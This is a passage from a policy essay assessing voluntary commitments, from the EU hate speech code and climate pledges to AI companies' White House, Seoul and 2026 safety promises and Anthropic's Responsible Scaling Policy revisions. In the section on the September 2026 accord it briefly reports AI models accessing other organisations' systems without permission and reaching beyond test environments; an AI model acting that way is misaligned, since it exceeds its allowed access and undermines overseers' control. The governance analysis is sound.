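Michalon compared results that the same group of organisations gathered in official and unofficial testing rounds. With few exceptions, companies removed more content within 24 hours during the official rounds. When INACH and 21 organisations began testing continuously in 2023, most companies fell well short of the code. These organisations campaign against hate speech and so are not neutral, but they also supplied all the data for the Commission's more favourable figures. The official rates are therefore best read as a measure of what companies could do when they were trying, rather than what they did for the rest of the year.

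The averages also hid large differences between countries. In the 2019 test, Facebook removed none of the 52 posts that a Polish organisation reported to it. In Greece, the companies removed one of 36 posts and restricted access to another. Yet in the 2020 test, Facebook removed everything that testers reported in Austria, Belgium, France and Germany. The Polish organisation's co-founder blamed the Polish government, which he said had pressed Facebook not to remove extremist content. Berecz also suspected that companies took more care where laws were strict or governments were pushing them. If so, national governments caused some of the code's apparent effect.

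The Commission did not run another official round until November 2025, after the code had become part of the EU's Digital Services Act. In that round, companies removed 60.6% of the content in 3,356 reports and reviewed 57.7% of the reports within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) states that the method has changed too much to compare these results with those of earlier rounds.

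Companies and testers now disagree about which reports should count and how to tell whether a company has reviewed them. TikTok received 362 reports, of which the official results treat 241 as valid, and the Commission attributes many errors to testers using the wrong channel. The Commission concluded that the platforms had kept their promise to review most reports within a day. But testers can see only whether a company replies or removes the post, and by that measure YouTube reviewed 20% of their reports in time (INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026)).

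### The Munich accord on election deepfakes

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies announced an accord on AI-made images, audio and video that could deceive voters in that year's elections. The companies, which included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, promised to take "reasonable precautions" (PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024)). The accord later reached 27 signatories (the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*).

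The accord's eight commitments included working on tools to detect deceptive content, responding to its spread, publishing company policies, consulting outside experts and educating voters. The accord did not ban such content and largely described work that companies had already begun (Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024)). The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

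The commitments were also nearly impossible to break, because a platform could say it took reasonable precautions whether it labeled half of the AI-made videos on its site or one in fifty.

Several people tried to find out what the companies had done, and all had to ask the companies themselves. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, demanded specific answers in May 2024 and published replies from 19 companies in August (MeriTalk (2024)). The signatories also posted their own accounts on the accord's website. Adobe's entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* opens with its role as co-founder of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which dates from 2019.

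The Brennan Center conducted the most systematic review, writing to signatories in December 2024 and publishing its ratings the following February. Its *Appendix* (2025) explains that reviewers assumed each company's account was truthful and did not check it against outside information, so the ratings reflect only how substantive and complete the accounts were.

The labelling of AI-made content is one of the few parts of this work that an outsider could easily measure. A tester could upload 100 AI-made videos to each platform, with the hidden markers that some AI tools add, and count how many were labelled. Repeating the test on a platform that had not signed the accord would provide the missing comparison. The accord did not assign anyone to run such tests. They would also miss some of the worst cases, because people who want to deceive voters can remove the markers. Google has extended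 its marking system, SynthID, to text since the accord, but experts told CyberScoop that such systems are immature and easy to bypass.

Even if election deepfakes fell measurably, it would be hard to credit the accord, because most of the largest platforms signed it and had already been working on the problem.

### Secure by Design

In May 2024, 68 software companies signed the Secure by Design pledge, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had drawn up. Each company had one year from signing to show the public that it had made measurable progress towards seven goals:

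- more customers using multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password
- fewer default passwords
- the elimination of entire types of software flaw
- more customers installing security updates
- a published policy telling researchers how to report flaws
- fuller public records of the flaws in the company's products
- better data for customers investigating a break-in

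The pledge set a deadline but no numerical targets, so a company with 20% of its customers using multi-factor authentication could meet it by raising that share to 21%. CISA had wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted them, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Outsiders can check some of the goals. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that CISA could collect data on disclosure policies and records of flaws because they are public. No single source showed whether a company had stopped using default passwords or eliminated a type of flaw, so the agency relied on what companies published about those goals.

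After six months, 248 companies had signed, and Cable knew of about 15 reports that showed concrete progress. He praised Fortinet for requiring its customers to receive automatic updates, and Microsoft for going beyond the pledge by promising to publish records of all flaws in its cloud products. Another signatory, Snowflake, announced that it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025, a change that any of its customers could check.

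CISA decided not to remove companies from the pledge for doing nothing. Instead, it planned a web page linking to progress reports, so that a company's absence would be visible. By mid-2025 CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies out of more than 250 signatories, beneath a notice that the agency neither enforces nor verifies the pledge. Google was not on the page even though it had publicised its own security improvements, so a company's absence does not show that it did nothing. The short list may mainly reflect how little effort CISA was putting into it. Cable had left in January 2025, and the two other advisers who led the programme announced their departure in April. Companies kept signing, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, by the security firm Bright Defense, puts the number of signatories at 367 in 2026.

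Some of the promised practices were spreading without the pledge. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examined 40 of Germany's largest listed companies, most of them outside the business-software industry that CISA was addressing. In 2023, half of them gave security researchers a public way to report flaws. By a later check, 37 did, and the number with a full disclosure programme had risen from 19 to 29. New EU security rules were coming and may have sped up these changes. An American software firm that published a disclosure policy in 2025 may also have been following a trend. The policies and flaw records are public, so researchers could compare signatories with similar software firms that did not sign, at least on those two goals.

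### Microsoft's and Google's climate goals

Microsoft promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, and by 2050 to remove all the carbon it has ever emitted (OPB's *Microsoft’s climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI* (2026)). Google said in 2021 that it aimed to reach net-zero emissions by 2030. The goal includes halving its emissions from their 2019 level and running on carbon-free electricity around the clock, according to ESG Dive. Both companies count their suppliers' emissions as well as their own.

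Both companies are far from meeting their targets. Microsoft's emissions rose from 16.2 million to 20.3 million tonnes in its 2025 financial year, about 58% above the 2020 baseline (The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%*). Google's 2025 emissions were 81% above the 2019 level. Google would have to cut its emissions by 72% from the 2025 level to reach half the 2019 level by 2030.

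AI data centres are the main reason. Google's electricity use grew by 37% in 2025, yet emissions from its own operations fell by 2% because it bought so much clean power. Its suppliers' emissions rose by 25%, partly because they make its equipment in parts of Asia where clean electricity is scarce (Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*).

Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) also attributes the rise in emissions to data centres, as well as to a change in what the company buys. Microsoft used to buy certificates from existing wind and solar farms, which let it count ordinary electricity as renewable without adding any clean power to the grid. It has paused these purchases, which critics had long called greenwashing, according to S&P Global (2026). As a result, electricity rose from nearly 2% of Microsoft's reported emissions to 13%. This accounts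 for roughly 2.3 million of the 4.1 million extra tonnes, though some of that must come from using more power. So a good part of the year's increase was pollution that the certificates would previously have hidden. The pause moved Microsoft further from its target on paper, but it may be better for the climate.

The goals have probably changed what the companies buy. Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025, eight times as much as in 2019. By the time of its *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025), Microsoft had contracted 34 gigawatts of carbon-free electricity, about eighteen times the 2020 figure. Not all of the contracted projects are running yet.

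Each company also estimates what it would have emitted otherwise. Microsoft's model gives 34 million tonnes instead of 20 million, and Google says its footprint would have been five times larger. Neither estimate isolates the effect of the promise. Google's calculation includes steps it took in normal operations, such as using more efficient hardware, which a company with a large electricity bill would want anyway. Such a company would also need new sources of power, and some of the cheapest might be clean.

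Carbon removal is better evidence that the promise mattered. Microsoft pays other firms to take carbon dioxide out of the air, which gives it no electricity and no product to sell. A company without a climate goal would have little reason to do this. The projects Microsoft added in 2025 should remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, an average of about 1.5 million tonnes a year, or 7% of what the company now emits.

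Rivals are not a good comparison, because they made similar promises. *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Meta is reconsidering its own 2030 goal as AI drives up its emissions. Neither Microsoft nor Google has formally broken its promise, since 2030 has not arrived. Google now stresses that its goals were always "intentionally aspirational". Microsoft denies lowering its ambition, but *Microsoft’s Clean Energy Reversal Collides With Virginia’s Climate Goals* (Paullin, 2026) reports that the company had backed away from a key climate promise.

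### Numbers, dates and outside counts

The clearest change followed the hate speech code, which had a numerical target, a 24-hour deadline and outside testers. The election accord had none of these, and nobody can say what it changed. The three features may have made the code more effective, but outside testing also makes change easier to detect, so pledges without it would look ineffective even if they had worked.

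Comparing promises within one company partly avoids this problem. The code set a minimum share of reports to be reviewed within 24 hours, but no minimum for telling people the outcome. In 2022 the hate speech testers found that YouTube reviewed 83.3% of reports within 24 hours and told people the outcome in 13.5% of cases. This suggests that YouTube focused on meeting the minimum. Facebook, however, did better on the promise without a minimum, telling people the outcome in 84.9% of cases and reviewing 63.8% within 24 hours.

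The difficulty of the target also matters. "A majority" was so low a threshold that companies could let their review rate fall by 26 percentage points and still comply. Microsoft may well miss its more demanding climate target, but trying to meet it has led the company to pay for carbon removal on a large scale. The easier promise has the better record of compliance, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

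Deadlines did little by themselves. Secure by Design gave companies only a year, but nothing happened to those that missed the deadline. The climate goals gave companies about ten years, during which their emissions could rise without any of them breaking a promise. Those goals have stayed in the news because both companies publish an emissions figure every year. They could stop publishing it, as nearly a third of the firms with 2020 emissions targets did.

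Outside counts also need funding. The organisations that tested the hate speech code were at first unpaid, and most told Michalon that the work strained their staff and budgets. EU money later covered much of the cost, but the Polish group whose 52 reports Facebook ignored took part in the 2019 test unpaid.

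## Have AI companies done what they promised governments?

AI companies have made three large sets of promises to governments: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Researchers have scored the 2023 promises in detail. The main Seoul promise was due in February 2025. The companies did not set dates for the 2026 promises until December of that year.

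### The eight promises of 2023

Seven companies made the first promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. In a three-page document agreed with the Biden administration, they promised to:

- have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
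- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made sound and images
- report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and suitable uses
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- support work on society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early

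The July version covered models more powerful than those already on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that built nothing stronger could have argued that much of the text did not yet apply to it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until laws on the same subjects took effect.

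### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The White House set up no system for monitoring the promises or telling the public about progress. Wang and colleagues tried to fill that gap by dividing the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting the original text. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the words required, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest through discussion.

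To score the promise to "empower trust and safety teams", the researchers required a company to identify such a team publicly and to show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, which OpenAI missed despite doing best overall. Google and Inflection had made trust and safety checks part of preparing a model for launch, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

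When a commitment was vaguely worded, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### What the companies scored

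Wang and colleagues found that companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Companies scored unevenly across the indicators, as the table shows.

| What companies promised | Companies credited, out of 16 |
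|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Establish or join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Red-team for every type of risk in the text | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 (Anthropic) |
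| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The average overstates how well the companies kept their promises. They scored 92% on marking AI-made sound and images, but the researchers gave full marks to the half of them that made no models producing either. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the average across all 16 companies falls to about 46%.

The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of these companies mostly do not develop models, so they had little to protect. Others may have had good security and kept quiet about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. But secrecy cannot explain all the zeros, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points. The average for rewarding people who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Companies have even less excuse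 for silence here, because a reward can attract outsiders only if they know about it.

### What the score leaves out

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so the score measures disclosed compliance. Companies would lose points for promises they kept but didn't disclose, and could gain points by describing poor work well.

A score of zero is not evidence of a broken promise, because the companies had promised to report to the public under only one of the eight commitments. The researchers acknowledge this, but they make a good case for grading companies on openness. They argue that the promises were public and prominent, that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or profits. They also point out that each company could control its score because the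 grades relied on its own documents.

Reporting from a year after the first signatures suggests that some high marks were generous. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who found that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's programme for rewarding reports of flaws excluded problems with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded ways of getting a model to help with misuse. OpenAI had still earned full marks for its programme by the end of the year. It may have widened the programme by then, or the test may have been easy to pass.

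Red-teaming is a more serious example. OpenAI earned its points for testing models internally and externally, yet it reportedly rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower from the company told the Washington Post. If a rubric scores only whether a company tests its models, a week of testing earns the same point as six months. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders did not know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies had tested for.

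Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company with a model to sell would do that anyway. The researchers supplemented their own reading with an automated search for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, at least six months before any company signed. So a company could earn credit for something it did before it made the promise.

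Selection is another problem. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged less than 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, were also the six highest scorers. The forum's technical guidance may have helped them, but its members include the largest developers of advanced models, which have the most staff and the most reason to write safety documents.

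The Frontier Model Forum may be the clearest sign that the promises changed something. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they promised to establish or join a body for sharing safety information. They may already have been planning it, and sharing information need not change how a company builds its models. But the forum was a new organisation that did what the promise described, while most of the points in the rubric cannot establish that a company did something new.

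Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did about each part and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate how much the commitment changed their behavior, but researchers could compare their answers with their earlier conduct.

### Safety frameworks by February 2025

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required each company to publish a specific kind of document by a set date. At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati firms as well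 as American ones.

Each framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, and had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company promised not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. This promise was far more demanding than any of the eight made to the White House, although each company could choose its own thresholds.

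By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to a count by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| When the framework first appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (as a draft) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before they promised to, so the promise cannot be why they wrote them. The seven companies that published in February 2025, the month the frameworks were due, are better evidence of an effect, because so many companies are unlikely to have finished that month independently of the promise. The promise probably determined when they published, and for some it may have determined whether they published at all. Eight signatories had still published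 nothing that METR counted, and they faced no formal penalty.

Most of the frameworks name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and set capability thresholds at which the company must add safeguards. They differ in how precise the thresholds are and how firmly the company promises to stop. xAI's draft met the deadline, but the company took about six months to issue a revised version that it had said it would issue within three.

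Publishing a safety framework was only the first thing the companies promised at Seoul. A company could publish a framework and then fail to follow it, or weaken it later. On 7 July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that, according to a new outside review, leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The broadcaster's summary does not name the review. It may have been the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven graders assess nine companies.

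When reviewers score companies against their own promises, a company can raise its score by promising less. If it promises to test for ten dangers and tests for eight, it scores 80%. If it then rewrites the promise to cover six and tests for six, it scores 100%, even though it now does less. To catch this, reviewers must compare each new version of a promise with the old one or grade every company against the same outside standard.

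### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed what the White House called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

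Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models, the most capable ones, should have four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
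2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The clause about breaking into systems was clearly a response to earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

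According to press reports, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the companies met Trump. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Two of the people who described the meeting to Politico said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text (reports summarised in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). So one of the companies that would have to keep the accord's promises appears to have been their main author, which may help explain why the promises specify a structure but no level of safety.

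Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the companies agreed to the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it. Both companies had been among the first to sign commitments in 2023 and had scored well on the rubric. These two large rivals can now release models without having made the same promises as the signatories, though their decision not to sign does not show that they are less careful.

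The accord has no penalties, and at first it had no dates. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This is in tension with the third layer, which depends on an outsider being able to do roughly that.

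### A start, or a loophole?

Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, and Huang said the companies were "moving together as one". Both were arguing that a joint promise reassures each company that its rivals will take the same care. The argument would be more convincing if Microsoft and Amazon had signed and the companies could see one another's audit results.

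In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

Critics objected to both the accord's terms and its lack of force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection applies to any voluntary promise, however well written, and its strength depends partly on whether the accord takes the place of a law.

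Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, made a narrower criticism. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she described a "giant loophole" in the accord's provision for independent assessment and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. But requiring an "independent" auditor does little if a company can choose one with no recognised qualifications, and the environmental programmes give reason to worry even about qualified ones.

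### Dates, and what the companies have delivered

On 3 December 2026, representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the first deadlines. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
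| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

The last item, the board meeting, is weaker than the others because the companies "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that tried and failed to hold the meeting would still have kept its word.

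The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards for its controls are due, so the auditor may at first have no agreed standards to audit against. Starting early could be useful if the auditor helps the company see what is missing, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later have to judge its own work. The board committee could meet to review compliance on the day the standards take effect. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and none of the five items requires a company to publish the findings.

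By the first week of December, the companies had delivered a timetable. None of the deadlines had passed, so it was too early to accuse anyone of breaking the accord. No signatory seems to have publicly named an auditor by then, though some may have hired one without announcing it.

It will be fairly easy to check whether companies meet the first deadlines, such as announcing a roadmap by 31 December. It will be harder to tell whether the commitments changed their behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed by 2024 to let a government institute examine their models, so outside scrutiny would not be new to them. Wang and colleagues' evidence includes no such agreement for Nvidia or Meta, so those companies may have to change more.

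Microsoft and Amazon provide a small comparison group. If they also appoint outside auditors and set up board committees in early 2027, customers, investors or the recent incidents may explain the change better than the accord does. If only the six signatories do so, there will be stronger evidence that the accord changed their behavior. The evidence would be stronger still if a signatory delayed a release because its auditor found that a control did not work.

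## What happens when keeping an AI safety promise becomes expensive?

The hardest promise to keep in an AI company's safety framework is to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. It is easy to keep while the company's models are weak. It becomes much harder once a model nears a capability threshold, the promised safeguards are not ready and rivals are only a few months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI both came close to that position in 2026. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it paused some training anyway in the summer and delayed more in November. OpenAI kept its promise and in August slowed work on a model called Astra.

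### Tests, thresholds and the right to amend

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

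Anthropic promised that before training a level 3 model, it would protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. It also promised that before releasing one, it would have experts try to extract dangerous help from the model, and would release it only if the experts failed.

Dangerous abilities can appear partway through training, so Anthropic built in a safety margin. It would repeat its tests whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had quadrupled. It also aimed to have the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units and the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but its next test would come at 396, well before the danger begins.

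If a test triggered and the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the model. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the test was too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. Allowing this is reasonable because early tests are often crude, but it gives a company that wants to continue a reason to find fault with the test.

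Anthropic also reserved the right to change the whole policy. Its board could do so after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, and had to publish any change before it took effect. The company expected most changes to be small, but it could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even without an emergency, the board could loosen the policy through the ordinary procedure.

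### The first amendments

Anthropic used this power about a year later. In October 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and admitted to a few small lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it did not design the tests to provide the sixfold margin. The next version of the policy raised the longest interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which may well be true. But in both cases the company missed a requirement and then relaxed it, so a later check would find fewer lapses even if its conduct stayed the same.

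In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define level 4 before it had a level 3 model. When it released Claude 4 Opus that May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The publication later clarified that Anthropic had disclosed the change. The disclosure was in a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from its version history, where few people would look.

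The policy also led Anthropic to add safeguards. In May 2025 it switched on the level 3 safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In a post explaining its later changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had developed these classifiers to comply with the policy. We have only Anthropic's word for this, but it links a specific safeguard to a specific written requirement, which most signatories of voluntary commitments cannot do. In the same month Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of level 3 so that they no longer included stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from theft.

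### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and a list of stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

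Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high, and stronger models were available by the time those studies ended. Second, the US government had turned against regulation, so a warning from one company was unlikely to lead to rules for all of them. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher-level safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged in a report that the strongest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

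The third reason is the weakest defence of the change, because a pause was meant for exactly that situation. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that meeting the higher levels might take research breakthroughs. It promised to stop scaling if its models got ahead of its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

Anthropic argued mainly that if one careful developer stops and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic had taken the opposite view in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and ruled out judging a model's risk against that of other companies' models, so a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable.

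Anthropic did not break its promise. It conceded that the situation it feared, having to pause while others continued, had "not yet arisen". But two weeks before the rewrite, it had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks of misaligned models, and it published a report of that kind anyway. That threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, but the higher ones might have.

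In the keep, break or rewrite model, Anthropic chose to rewrite its promise. The original set no maximum length for a pause, so the cost of keeping it could have been enormous. Breaking it secretly would have been risky, because hundreds of employees knew what the policy required. Rewriting it brought criticism, but this does not seem to have deterred investors, who bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares nine months later.

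*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment without lowering any of its existing safeguards. The company therefore gave up a promise about its future conduct, and nothing changed immediately for the models it was selling.

### What the new policy still requires

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 requires a public report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. Anthropic also promises in it to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic would hold back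 its own highly capable models until its safeguards were as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which no company has a clear lead and at least one lacks strong safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

OpenAI had already given itself some of the same freedom. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. This clause applies only after a rival has released such a model, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because it expected that rivals might release one.

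Both clauses address the problem that a company loses customers if it alone is careful, but they also make each promise depend on the least careful competitor. If every company adopts such a clause, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026, and not all of the changes made it stricter. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but it also stopped giving every regular employee the complete reports, though at least 200 employees still receive them. The July version also clarified that the threshold for automated research is not crossed if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress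 steady.

### The critics and Amodei's reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. He objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, then decides for itself whether the argument is good. The policy partly addresses this by requiring an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. But the reviewer can only publish an opinion. The chief executive and another senior employee decide whether to go ahead, unless Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, in which case the board and the trust decide.

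The criticism spread well beyond specialists. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the promise to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, and the signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters the day trading began.

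In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top". He argues that a leading company can spread good practices by showing that they work and attracting the best staff. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but says the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

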